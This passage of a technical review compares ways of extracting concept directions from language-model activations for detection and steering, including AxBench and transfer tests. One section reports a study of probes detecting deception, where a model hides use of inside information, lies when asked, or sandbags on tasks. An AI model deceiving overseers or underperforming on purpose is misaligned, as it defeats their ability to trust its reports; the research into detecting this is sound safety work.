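These counts contain little information because so many scores are at or near the maximum. Each test set has 50 positive and 50 negative texts, so the AUROC is based on 2,500 pairwise comparisons, and each wrong comparison lowers it by 0.0004. The logistic probe scored exactly 1.0 in 67% of the combinations, and in each of those it scores higher than the difference of means if the latter gets a single comparison wrong. The average gain of 0.002 in the 54 easy combinations is equivalent to five comparisons.

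The shortage of training data adds to the problem. Henry had 400 training texts per combination, while the activations have between 2,048 and 2,560 dimensions, so many boundaries separate the training texts perfectly. Most of these boundaries will also score close to 1.0 on test texts that closely resemble the training texts. Which one makes one fewer mistake is then largely luck, and doesn't indicate which would work better on different material. Henry reports the win counts only for completeness.

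Henry's comparison tests on new examples from the same domains. The same group of language models wrote the training and test paragraphs, following the same procedure. Several models wrote about each topic, so a test paragraph may well share its topic with a training paragraph. LDA's correction for within-class covariance should work well under these conditions. The correction can do harm when the covariance changes, as the two-dimensional example showed, but the comparison doesn't test that case.

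Henry also compared the difference of means with uncentred PCA of the differences within pairs. The difference of means was better by 0.0071 (95% confidence interval 0.0033 to 0.0111), and it was better in all six models. At another layer, where the classes were furthest apart, its lead was 0.0045. Both gaps count as practical equivalence under a rule Henry fixed in advance. A small gap is expected because uncentred PCA on matched pairs approaches the difference of means when the average shift is large, and the median cosine between the two directions was 0.99.

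The gap between PCA and the difference of means did not shrink when Henry increased the training set from 10 pairs to 200, so PCA's deficit is a bias that more data of the same kind would not remove. The gap was also much larger where the two directions diverged. The difference of means led by 0.139 when their cosine was below 0.90, but by only 0.003 when it was at least 0.99.

The trend is plausible, but the sizes are doubtful. The group averages, including 0.025 for intermediate cosines, imply an overall gap of about 0.028, four to six times what Henry reports for the two layers. The practical advice still holds. A researcher can compute both directions, check their cosine before looking at any test data, and treat a low value as a warning that the choice between them will matter.

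### Similar scores, different questions

A rhetorical question makes a point instead of asking for information. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* tests whether a direction for this distinction carries over between Twitter and Reddit in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The Twitter dataset has 4,997 questions, each with the tweet before it, and the Reddit dataset has 971, each within its paragraph. The researchers reduced each dataset's activations to their first 64 principal components before fitting the probes. Even the smaller training set, with 384 questions, has six times as many examples as dimensions, so the trained probes can't fit just any set of labels.

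Within a dataset, the difference of means reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the deeper layers. The logistic probe and a linear support vector machine reached 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. When the researchers fitted the probes on one website and tested them on the other, the AUROCs fell to around 0.7 to 0.8, a modest drop given how much the two kinds of text differ. Judged by AUROC alone, the models would seem to have a general direction for rhetorical questions.

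The directions hardly support that conclusion. For every extractor, the cosine between the Twitter and Reddit directions was low, typically 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers also compared how the transferred direction and one fitted on the target dataset ranked the same questions. For the trained probes, the rank correlation often fell to 0.5 or below in deeper layers. Any two probes that both predict the label will have somewhat correlated rankings. On balanced data, probes with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 that had nothing else in common would have a rank correlation of about 0.26. The transferred and target-fitted directions therefore share something beyond the label, but they still differ substantially.

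The researchers also compared the 20% of questions that each direction ranked highest. They divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one, a measure called the Jaccard index. The index was often below 0.2. For the Reddit test set of 484 questions, an index below 0.2 means that two lists of 97 share at most about 32 questions. Two random lists would share about 19.

Overlap was higher among the lowest-ranked 20%, at 0.3 to 0.4, and the researchers infer that rhetorical questions vary more than informational ones. Class sizes could produce the same pattern in the Reddit data, where about 63% of questions are rhetorical, so the top 20% is drawn from a larger pool than the bottom 20%. Two probes that separated the classes perfectly but ordered the questions within each class independently would have an overlap of about 0.19 at the top and 0.37 at the bottom. Class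 sizes do not explain the pattern on Twitter, where only 47% of questions are rhetorical.

Two extractors trained on the same data can also rank examples differently. On Reddit, the trained probes were barely more accurate than the difference of means, yet their cosine with it was only about 0.5. Across the two datasets, the overlap between their lists of top-scoring examples was around 0.25. The logistic probe and the support vector machine gave almost the same direction everywhere. Someone choosing the clearest cases for a person to read would get largely different selections from the difference of means and a logistic probe, even where their AUROCs match.

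Reading the questions explains some of the disagreement. The researchers ranked the Reddit paragraphs along two difference-of-means directions from Qwen3-32B, one fitted on each website. The paragraphs ranked highest along the Reddit direction tended to be long arguments that introduce each new step with rhetorical questions. The Twitter direction ranked a paragraph of legal advice first, apparently because it ends with a joke question, while the Reddit direction ranked it 230th. The paragraph ranked second along the Twitter direction contains several real requests for clarification, and the human label marks it as not rhetorical.

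Length may also affect transfer. The top 1% of paragraphs averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction, compared with 58.5 for the average Reddit paragraph. The researchers mention length as a rough proxy for the kind of argument each direction picks out. But both directions may also respond to length itself, which would help them transfer if rhetorical questions tend to appear in longer texts on both websites.

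### Deception in unfamiliar settings

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, set a harder task. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained logistic probes on responses in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played a role that gave it a reason to lie. After they removed ambiguous responses, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remained. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each response and tested the probe on three other datasets. For comparison, they trained probes on the target data, using only the first 100 principal components of the source activations.

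| Target dataset | Situation | AUROC, probe trained on role-play | AUROC, probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | The model reports a trade and can hide that it used inside information | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | Having hidden it, the model has to answer a direct question about it | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | The model has instructions to do badly on purpose on some tasks | 0.606 | 0.869 |

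The last column shows that the 100 components contain enough information to detect deception in all three datasets. The role-play probe failed on two of them because it weighted the components poorly for those datasets.

Yoo and Skapars then used a greedy search to look for a subset of the 100 components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. The search starts with no components and tries adding each one in turn. For each candidate, it trains a logistic probe on the role-play data, using only the candidate and the components already chosen, and measures AUROC on labelled target examples. It keeps the component that gives the highest AUROC and repeats until no candidate adds more than 0.001. To avoid testing on the examples that guided the search, they chose the components on four fifths of the target data and scored the probe on the remaining fifth, rotating through all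 five parts.

The greedy search ended with an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. These components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the targets. Choosing the same number of components by variance gave much lower scores on those two datasets. On Insider Trading Confirm, it did as well as the greedy search, so that dataset provides little evidence either way.

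Most of the components that transferred were not the ones the role-play probe relied on. Yoo and Skapars measured a probe's reliance on a component by multiplying the size of the component's weight by its standard deviation. When they kept only the components with the highest values, the probe transferred about as poorly as the original. Of the top 15 components by this measure, the greedy search chose one for Insider Trading Report, one for Sandbagging and none for Insider Trading Confirm.

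Ranking the components by the weights of a probe trained on the target didn't solve the problem either. It worked fairly well on Insider Trading Report, but on Sandbagging it gave an AUROC below 0.5. This seems odd at first, because these are the components that best separate the target classes. The distance between the class means on the target, as scored by a source probe, is a sum over components:

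w·Δμ = w₁Δμ₁ + w₂Δμ₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the weight learned on the source and Δμᵢ is the gap between the target classes along component i. A component helps only if the two have the same sign. Suppose a component mainly tracks whether a response contains a flat denial, and liars deny more often than honest speakers in the role-play but less often in another dataset. The component then separates the classes well in both datasets, but a probe trained on the role-play will apply it with the wrong sign in the other. Ranking components by the size of their weights misses this sign change, but the greedy search detects it because it checks every candidate against target labels.

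Using target labels also limits what the greedy result can show. Yoo and Skapars call it an upper bound, since anyone with those labels could train on them directly. It is also unclear whether the role-play data taught the probe anything transferable. Even random weights would have the right sign on about half of 100 components, and a search guided by target labels could pick a good subset of that half. Rotating the test data doesn't rule this out. Repeating the search after shuffling the role-play labels would show how high an AUROC the search can reach by itself.

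A second selection method avoids the problem because it uses no target data. Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight most and eight least activating role-play examples for each component. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasts deflecting a question with providing details. A probe on the 19 components reached 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging, achieving 78% and 25% of the greedy search's improvement, respectively.

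On Insider Trading Report, restricting a logistic probe to suitable components raised its AUROC by 0.175 for a single model and a single source dataset, without any change of extractor. Henry's switch from the difference of means to LDA gained 0.117 even in the hard combinations. These gains come from different data, so they don't show which choice matters more in general, but they suggest that comparing extractors on the full activation leaves out a large source of variation.

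### A baseline from surface features

Some of the role-play probe's most heavily weighted components seem to track wording. GPT-5-mini described two of them as contrasts between denial and admission that depend largely on an explicit "No" or "Yes". A probe may reach a respectable AUROC using such cues, which are visible in the text without looking inside the model. A classifier given only surface features shows how much of the score those features can explain.

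The classifier that reached 0.80 in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study of conflicting instructions is such a baseline. Its input was a row of zeros and ones for each prompt, recording which of 41 types of conflict the prompt contained, which of five styles the developer and the user each wrote in, and which of the two opposing instructions came from the developer. It did so well because Llama-3.1-8B follows some kinds of instruction much more readily than others.

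A more common control is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. In this study, that gave accuracies of 0.494 to 0.498, and the difference of means' accuracy of 0.81 would have looked impressive by comparison. Shuffling tests whether a probe can score well by fitting noise. It cannot show whether the probe only recognises the type of prompt, because shuffling also breaks the link between prompt type and outcome.

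LDA also passed the stricter test in two other models. It reached 0.951 in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 points above that model's surface baseline, and 0.930 in gpt-oss-20b, 16 points above its baseline. All these figures come from prompts of the same types as the training prompts, so they do not measure transfer.

In a transfer test, the researcher should fit the baseline on the source and apply it unchanged to the target, just as with the probe. The type of conflict would be useless as a feature if the target contained only new types, but length, punctuation and the presence of particular words can be measured in any text. For rhetorical questions, a baseline that used only token count would show how much of the AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 could come from length.

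### Near-perfect scores along different directions

The opposite mistake is to take a high transfer score as proof that the source and target share one direction. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) provide the largest set of examples in *From Stories to Features*. They had two language models write roughly two million short stories, in five languages and ten genres, for 1,036 concepts, each paired with its opposite, such as honesty and deception. For each concept, they computed a difference-of-means direction with one language, genre or generator left out, then tested it on the omitted stories. They also computed a direction from the omitted stories alone and compared the two.

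The ranges below cover the medians for three models with eight or nine billion parameters.

| Group left out | AUROC on that group | Cosine with the group's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997 to 0.999 | 0.947 to 0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.914 to 0.920 |
| One of the two generators | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.865 to 0.873 |

Changing the generator rotated the direction by about 30°. Sampling variation cannot explain this, because directions from two halves of the mixed collection, each as large as one generator's output, had a cosine of at least 0.994. But when Scherbakov and colleagues computed the transferred direction and the group's own direction from equal numbers of training stories, the two directions' median AUROCs differed by at most 0.002.

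This is largely because AUROC flattens near its maximum. Multiplying d′ by a cosine of 0.87 would lower an AUROC of 0.999 only to 0.996.

When training data is scarce, directions for the same concept can differ much more and still classify well, so good classification doesn't show that a direction is stable enough to interpret. With eight stories on each side, two independently computed directions had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, but their median AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories, the cosine rose above 0.9 and the AUROC to at least 0.985.

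Henry describes another reason why a direction can be unstable even when probes separate the concept well. In Gemma-2-2B, differences of means from two halves of 250 pairs had an average cosine of only 0.76, although probes trained on one half separated the other with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.999. The differences between paired texts are spread over many more dimensions in this model than in the others, so their average takes more data to estimate accurately. Removing the estimated direction from the activations left a new probe's score practically unchanged in Gemma, at about 0.95, but reduced it from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2.

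The story experiments use only the difference of means, so they can't show whether another extractor would transfer better. The stories also vary less than the list of languages and genres suggests, because every story about a concept follows the same one-sentence description of the contrast. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore also applied the directions to real conversations and web pages. For each concept and each opposite, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts out of 128,000 and asked another language model whether the passages that the direction responded to expressed the idea. That model confirmed at least one passage in about half of the texts.

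That result is useful for concepts that are rare in ordinary writing, but it is much weaker than an AUROC of 0.999. Every story expresses either the concept or its opposite, whereas most real texts express neither. A direction that separates honesty from deception almost perfectly may still give a high score to a text unrelated to either.

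## AxBench and its forerunners: the same directions scored for detection and for steering

A transfer test measures how well a direction detects a concept, but not whether adding the direction changes what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored the same directions on both detection and steering for hundreds of concepts. The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts about equally well, but the difference of means steered much better. Earlier comparisons also found that good detectors can be poor at steering. PCA's ranking is less settled, and in a 2026 re-run with AxBench concepts, one version of it did better than the difference of means.

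### How AxBench works

The concepts come from descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders had found in Google's Gemma-2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Language models wrote most of the descriptions, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models are instruction-tuned.

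Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative training texts, each made up of an instruction and a reply. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive replies and included the concept even where it hardly fitted. The Gemma model wrote the negative replies, which all concepts share, without any prompt about a concept. The difference of means between the two classes therefore reflects which model wrote the replies as well as the concept. It may also reflect genre, because the positive instructions come from the genre closest to the concept (prose, code or mathematics) and the negative ones come from a mixture.

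The detection test adds harder negatives, which are replies in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For a finance concept, the word might be "bank" in a reply about a river. A direction that responded only to GPT-4o-mini's style would fail on these texts.

Wu and colleagues score a text for the AUROC by taking the dot product of the direction with each token's activation and keeping the highest value, although their results section describes an average over tokens.

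For steering, they add the direction to the activations while Gemma answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests to chatbots. GPT-4o-mini grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any of the grades is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that mentions the concept awkwardly gets 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. An answer that ignores the concept gets 0, and so does gibberish full of it.

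### Where the two rankings part

| Extractor | Detection (AUROC), average | Detection, range over the four sites | Steering (0 to 2), average | Steering, range over the four sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.921 to 0.955 | 0.239 | 0.158 to 0.322 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.933 to 0.946 | 0.098 | 0.091 to 0.108 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.572 to 0.809 | 0.127 | 0.117 to 0.134 |
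| PCA | 0.652 | 0.559 to 0.714 | 0.105 | 0.083 to 0.128 |

The linear probe is a logistic probe without an offset. LAT (linear artificial tomography) is the PCA on random differences from the LessWrong comparison, here with each difference rescaled to length one. PCA uses only the positive texts and centres them on their own mean, so its direction describes how those texts differ from one another. PCA's low detection score is unsurprising, since other differences between the texts can easily outweigh the concept.

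The probe ties for first place at detection but comes last at steering. The order of the bottom three at steering means little, though, because their scores are so low. The smallest score above zero is 1, so the probe's average of 0.098 means that at least nine in ten of its answers scored zero. For the difference of means, at least three in four answers scored zero.

The probe may not have steered at all. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.17 for Gemma-2-9B on AxBench concepts without any steering, since an answer sometimes touches on a concept by chance. That score isn't strictly comparable because the paper used a different judge and longer answers, but it is higher than the averages for the probe, LAT and PCA. AxBench is therefore good evidence that the difference of means steers better than this probe,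 but weak evidence that PCA also steers better than the probe.

Comparing two ways of choosing a sparse autoencoder feature shows more directly that better detection does not always bring better steering. Wu and colleagues first used the feature whose description had supplied the concept, then the feature with the best AUROC on the training texts. Choosing by AUROC raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

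A single direction can still work well for both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues trained a direction, which they call ReFT-r1, to detect the concept and to make the positive replies more likely when added to the activations. It scored 0.938 on detection and 0.543 on steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher on steering, at 0.894.

### Does the protocol favour the difference of means?

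Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each method and concept. They tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the ten instructions, and reported its score on the other five. This removes the most obvious objection, that one method merely got a better strength than another. But choosing on five instructions is noisy, because a strength that works for one answer in ten will score zero on all five 59% of the time.

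The unit of strength is a bigger problem. The vector's length is the highest score of any text in the detection test along that direction, multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 5. Like the standard deviations in *Inference-Time Intervention*, this unit tends to give a trained probe a shorter vector than the difference of means. The range of factors may therefore be too narrow for the probe even if it is wide enough for the difference of means.

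Wu and colleagues trained one vector only to make the positive replies more likely, and it had the lowest steering score of all the methods, 0.026. This result is hard to explain for a vector made for steering, unless the scaling suited it poorly.

The probe's training settings also favoured detection. Wu and colleagues chose its learning rate, weight decay and number of passes through the data by AUROC on ten concepts. Stronger weight decay would have moved the probe towards the difference of means, and might have improved its steering while lowering AUROC only slightly. The probe that AxBench compares with the difference of means may therefore not be the one that steers best.

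GPT-4o-mini both wrote the positive training texts and graded the steered answers, so it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. This bias would mainly help methods that train Gemma to reproduce those texts, such as finetuning and ReFT-r1. The four extractors all learn from the same texts, so the bias is less likely to explain the gap between the difference of means and the probe.

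Human ratings give some support for using automatic judges. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people grade 296 answers from five methods, including PCA, the difference of means and no steering. The human scores ranked the five methods in the same order as the study's automatic judge, an open Qwen model, although the judge was stricter about fluency. The comparison didn't include a trained probe or AxBench's original judge.

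### What the detection scores say about transfer

AxBench's detection scores provide little evidence about transfer. Both the training and test texts come from GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, and a classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.914. The difference of means scores only 0.028 higher, so shared vocabulary could account for much of its performance.

The gap is wider when the concept is rare, as it is in real text. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, leaving about 1% positives, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that are flagged). The difference of means scored 0.71 to 0.79 across the four sites, the linear probe 0.68 to 0.73, the word counter 0.52 to 0.56 and PCA 0.04 to 0.16. On balanced texts, PCA's F1 was 0.70 to 0.77, but flagging every text would already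 give 0.67.

The difference of means and the probe are also closer here than in Henry's comparison, which may be partly because of the labels. Wu and colleagues label every token of a positive text as positive, even if the concept appears in only a few words. A probe trained to classify each token therefore has to fit many wrong labels, while averaging over tokens is less affected by them.

In one respect, the steering test is closer to a transfer test than the detection test, because the direction comes largely from GPT-4o-mini's writing but has to work on Gemma's own writing in response to new instructions. Differences in author or genre between the training classes can therefore weaken steering even if they don't lower the detection AUROC.

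### The utility comparison of 2023

*Representation Engineering* (2023) had already scored directions on three tasks, using one concept and one model, Llama-2-13B-chat. The concept was utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is, and the data were pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. The first task was to pick the more pleasant scenario. For the second, the researchers cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one while they added or subtracted the direction. They then used a sentiment classifier to check whether adding the direction produced more positive text than subtracting it. For the third, they removed the direction from the activations and measured how far accuracy fell.

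Logistic regression classified best, but its directions had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. PCA did well on all three tasks, and the difference of means did best overall. In a later summary, one of the researchers said that unsupervised methods such as PCA predict less well but are still quite good for interventions.

In an earlier run on the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat, logistic regression ranked about 83% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for random directions. All the directions had the same length when added to the activations, unlike in Marks and Tegmark's experiment on truth. The logistic direction still steered worse than the others in later layers, so a shorter vector cannot fully explain its weakness, at least for this concept. Plain PCA did poorly at removal, whereas PCA on the differences within pairs did well.

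The removal task favours the difference of means by construction. Removing Δμ from the activations makes the two class means coincide, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on the same data, by the argument in the study of quirky models. Removing a logistic direction leaves the rest of Δμ, which a new probe can use. A good removal score therefore shows that a direction is useful for erasing a concept, but it is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

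PCA also succeeded partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. They placed each scenario in a prompt that focuses on its pleasantness, and the first component then dominated the variance. Accuracy fell greatly without the prompt. AxBench doesn't prepare its data this way for PCA, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

### Steering measured against the loss of fluency

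von Rütte and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024 to several concepts in four 7B models, the base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Mistral. Human ratings of chatbot replies supplied the labels for humour, creativity and quality. For appropriateness, the researchers combined harmful and harmless requests with compliant replies and refusals. An appropriate reply either complies with a harmless request or refuses a harmful one.

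They added each direction in the 8 to 32 layers where it detected the concept best, then rescaled every activation to its original length. Strong steering makes a model write gibberish, so they divided the change in the concept's probability by the relative rise in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a fixed set of good replies. They fitted a smooth curve to this ratio across 31 steering strengths. The score is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values, and a score near 1 means roughly that steering can switch the concept fully on or off with little loss of fluency.

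The table averages the published scores over the four models.

| Concept in the steered replies | Difference of means | Logistic probe | PCA on random differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Humour | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Quality | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Appropriateness | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Compliance | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

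The difference of means has the highest average in three of the four models, and the logistic probe has the highest in Llama-2-chat. For truthfulness the two are nearly equal, unlike in *Inference-Time Intervention* and *The Geometry of Truth*. This may be because the score penalizes lost fluency, since the difference of means also disturbed the model more in Li and colleagues' experiment.

PCA's best result is for compliance, a concept that nobody had labelled. The compliance directions come from the appropriateness data, but they made the models comply or refuse regardless of whether the request was harmful. In Mistral, steering along the PCA direction moved the probability of compliance from 0.00 to 0.98. Half of the replies in such data may be refusals, which begin very differently from other replies, so the largest variance plausibly lies between complying and refusing. PCA would then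 have found a direction that strongly affects compliance instead of one for appropriateness.

Von Rütte and colleagues found that the logistic probe was clearly the best detector on the appropriateness data, with an accuracy of about 90% in the late layers of Llama-2-chat. Across all probes, better detection was clearly associated with higher steering scores only for truthfulness. Each steering score is the best of four choices for the number of layers, measured on 64 prompts, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

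### Later results with AxBench concepts

Xenos and colleagues (2026) avoid AxBench's problem with the unit of strength. They set the vector's length as a fraction of each activation's length, tried the same fractions for every method, and tuned the choice separately for each concept. On 50 AxBench concepts, PCA scored higher than the difference of means, reversing AxBench's ranking of the two. The scores were 0.53 and 0.48 in Gemma-2-9B, and 0.49 and 0.41 in Qwen3-8B.

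Xenos and colleagues keep several principal components, whereas Wu and colleagues use only the first, so the new result doesn't show that the first component alone works well. PCA's lead also depends on the task. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means did better on personality traits and emotions.

Another method in the same study uses a single component and comes closer to a fair test of PCA. It subtracts the mean of the negative texts from the positive activations, takes the main direction of what remains, and uses the difference of means to set that direction's sign. The method resembles the uncentred PCA described earlier because the positive activations keep their shift from the negative mean. It scored 0.44 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Qwen3-8B, a little below the difference of means. In AxBench, PCA scored only 0.128 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.322 for the difference of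 means.

Xenos and colleagues also show how much a confound can harm steering. They skewed the training texts for ten concepts so that about 90% came from one group of topics, and used a variant of the difference of means that subtracts the average of all concepts' means instead of the mean of the neutral texts. The variant's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Deleting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

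On the ordinary AxBench data, this variant beat the plain difference of means in all three models tested. That would make sense if the gap in authorship matters, because the variant largely cancels out whatever the positive texts for all concepts share. The study did not include a logistic probe, so it does not show whether the probe would still do poorly in AxBench with a better choice of strength.

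A method can also steer well but detect poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained two kinds of adapter, small additions to a model, on the 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The adapters scored 0.867 and 0.914 on steering, but only 0.571 and 0.686 on detection when used as probes. The steering scores come from shorter answers and different instructions, so they can't be compared with those of Wu and colleagues. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes another part of the AxBench ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. This doesn't affect the order of the extractors.

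*SwordBench* (2026) finds that logistic regression and linear support vector machines consistently detect concepts best in image models, but that simpler statistical methods can find truer directions in clean datasets.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a better predictor of steering than detection, namely how well the model's own output layer can decode a concept from an intermediate activation. The difference of means steers well when this decoding works. If the concept is present but the output layer can't decode it, the direction that separates the classes doesn't line up with anything that changes the output. This would explain why a high AUROC is such a poor guide to steering, but the study tests it on 24 two-sided concepts, far fewer than AxBench has. Sadeghi and Becker find that the best place to steer also depends on the concept, the layer, the texts and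 the intervention method, even with side effects held fixed.

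## Between the best probe and the difference of means

The steering comparisons so far set one fixed direction against another, usually a trained probe against the difference of means. Neither is necessarily the best choice, because a continuous path of directions runs from LDA to the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering at 14 points along this path and found that the two tasks work best with different directions. An older distinction from brain imaging explains why this might be so.

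### Filters and patterns

A brain scanner records many channels, each of which mixes several sources. Researchers often train a linear classifier on these channels and use its weights to infer where in the brain a signal comes from. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn against this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They distinguish between filters and patterns. A filter is the set of weights that best recovers a signal from the channels, while a pattern describes how much each channel changes when the signal changes. The filter can mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates before removing tissue. It may put a large weight on a channel that contains only noise, because that noise helps cancel noise in another channel.

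In a language model, the coordinates of an activation take the place of the channels. To get the pattern for a direction w, regress each coordinate of h on the score w·h. The slopes are

pattern = (total covariance) w / (variance of the score)

and since the denominator is a single number, the pattern points along the total covariance times w. Brain researchers still use this conversion. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to the weights of support vector machines.

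For LDA, w is Σ⁻¹Δμ, and the total covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying them gives

Δμ + π(1 − π) Δμ (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) = [1 + π(1 − π)D²] Δμ

where D² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ is the square of the LDA direction's d′. The bracket is a positive number, so the result points along Δμ. LDA is therefore the filter for a concept, and the difference of means is the corresponding pattern.

The two-dimensional example from the first section confirms this. The total covariance is [[2, 2], [2, 5]] and the LDA direction is (5, −2). Their product is (2·5 − 2·2, 2·5 − 5·2) = (6, 0), which points in the same direction as Δμ = (2, 0). The filter gives the second coordinate a weight of −2, although the concept does not affect that coordinate. If the second coordinate represented sentence length, steering along the filter would change the model's representation of both sentence length and the concept.

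The pattern describes how activations differ between the two groups of examples, but the concept may not cause all of that difference. In the confounded version of the example, where the source gap is (2, 4), LDA returns (1, 0). Multiplying the total covariance, [[2, 4], [4, 9]], by (1, 0) gives (2, 4), which still includes the confound. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) therefore assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used to estimate the direction. Even then, the pattern only shows where the concept appears in the activations, and later layers may respond to just part of it.

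### A guarantee for the worst case

In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gives another reason to steer along the difference of means. She assumes that the model's later layers compute a linear score β·h + α for the concept, but that the researcher doesn't know β. The researcher's labels may be noisy, or may describe a slightly different concept from the model's.

The only assumption is that the model's score predicts the researcher's labels better than the best constant guess does, under one of the usual convex losses. β·Δμ is then positive, by the proof given in the discussion of the quirky models.

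Adding a step of length a along a unit vector u changes the model's score by a(β·u). A researcher who knew β would steer along β. Belrose instead looks for the u that does best in the worst case over all β that satisfy the assumption. She splits β into two parts:

β = bΔμ + r

where b is positive and r is perpendicular to Δμ. If u has any component perpendicular to Δμ, there is some β whose r points so strongly against that component that β·u is negative. The step then lowers the score it was supposed to raise. If u points along Δμ, r drops out and the change always has the right sign. A further theorem shows that these awkward cases do satisfy the assumption, because any β with β·Δμ > 0 can beat a constant guess after suitable rescaling and a suitable offset.

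In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model uses β = (1, 3). A step of length one along the difference of means raises its score by 1. The same step along the LDA direction lowers it by about 0.19, although LDA is by far the better detector.

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. A score can beat a constant guess with arbitrarily small weights, so the worst-case effect can be arbitrarily close to zero. The worst cases are also rather implausible. The score (1, 3) separates the classes with an AUROC of only 0.57, and a model that relies on the concept probably has a better score. If the model's β lay along the LDA direction, LDA would steer more strongly than the difference of means for a step of the same length. Belrose's argument therefore makes the difference of means the safe choice for someone who knows nothing about β, but not necessarily the most effective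 one. The argument also doesn't account for other changes the step makes in the model.

### Steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker build their path from the regularised form of LDA:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length one

A larger λ brings the direction closer to the difference of means. They state λ in units of

τ = tr(Σ)/d

which is the average within-class variance per dimension. At λ = τ, the measured covariance and a spherical covariance with the same total variance count equally.

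In the two-dimensional example, τ is 3, and setting λ = τ gives the direction (4, −1). Its AUROC is 0.994, compared with 0.999 for LDA and 0.92 for the difference of means. Its cosine with Δμ is 0.97, compared with 0.93 for LDA. A moderate λ can thus bring a direction closer to Δμ with little loss in AUROC.

The three models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all instruction-tuned. Sadeghi and Becker used the true and false reference answers from TruthfulQA for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They estimated the directions on half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the other half. They took all activations from a layer a little under halfway through each model.

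To steer, they add a‖h‖w to the activation, where a is the strength. For truthfulness, they measure the effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they end a prompt with "Overall, the experience was" and measure the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative words.

Comparing directions at the same strength would be unfair, because one direction may disturb the model more than another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare them at the same side effect K, which is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. They measure K on 200 Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the concept. They steer along each direction at six strengths and interpolate to find its effect at the fixed value of K. That value is the K produced by steering along the difference of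 means at a set strength, and it is small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

This removes an advantage that the difference of means may have had in *Inference-Time Intervention*, where the difference of means disturbed ordinary text more than the probe did. The control is incomplete because K covers only the next token after neutral sentences, so two directions with the same K could disrupt the task to different degrees.

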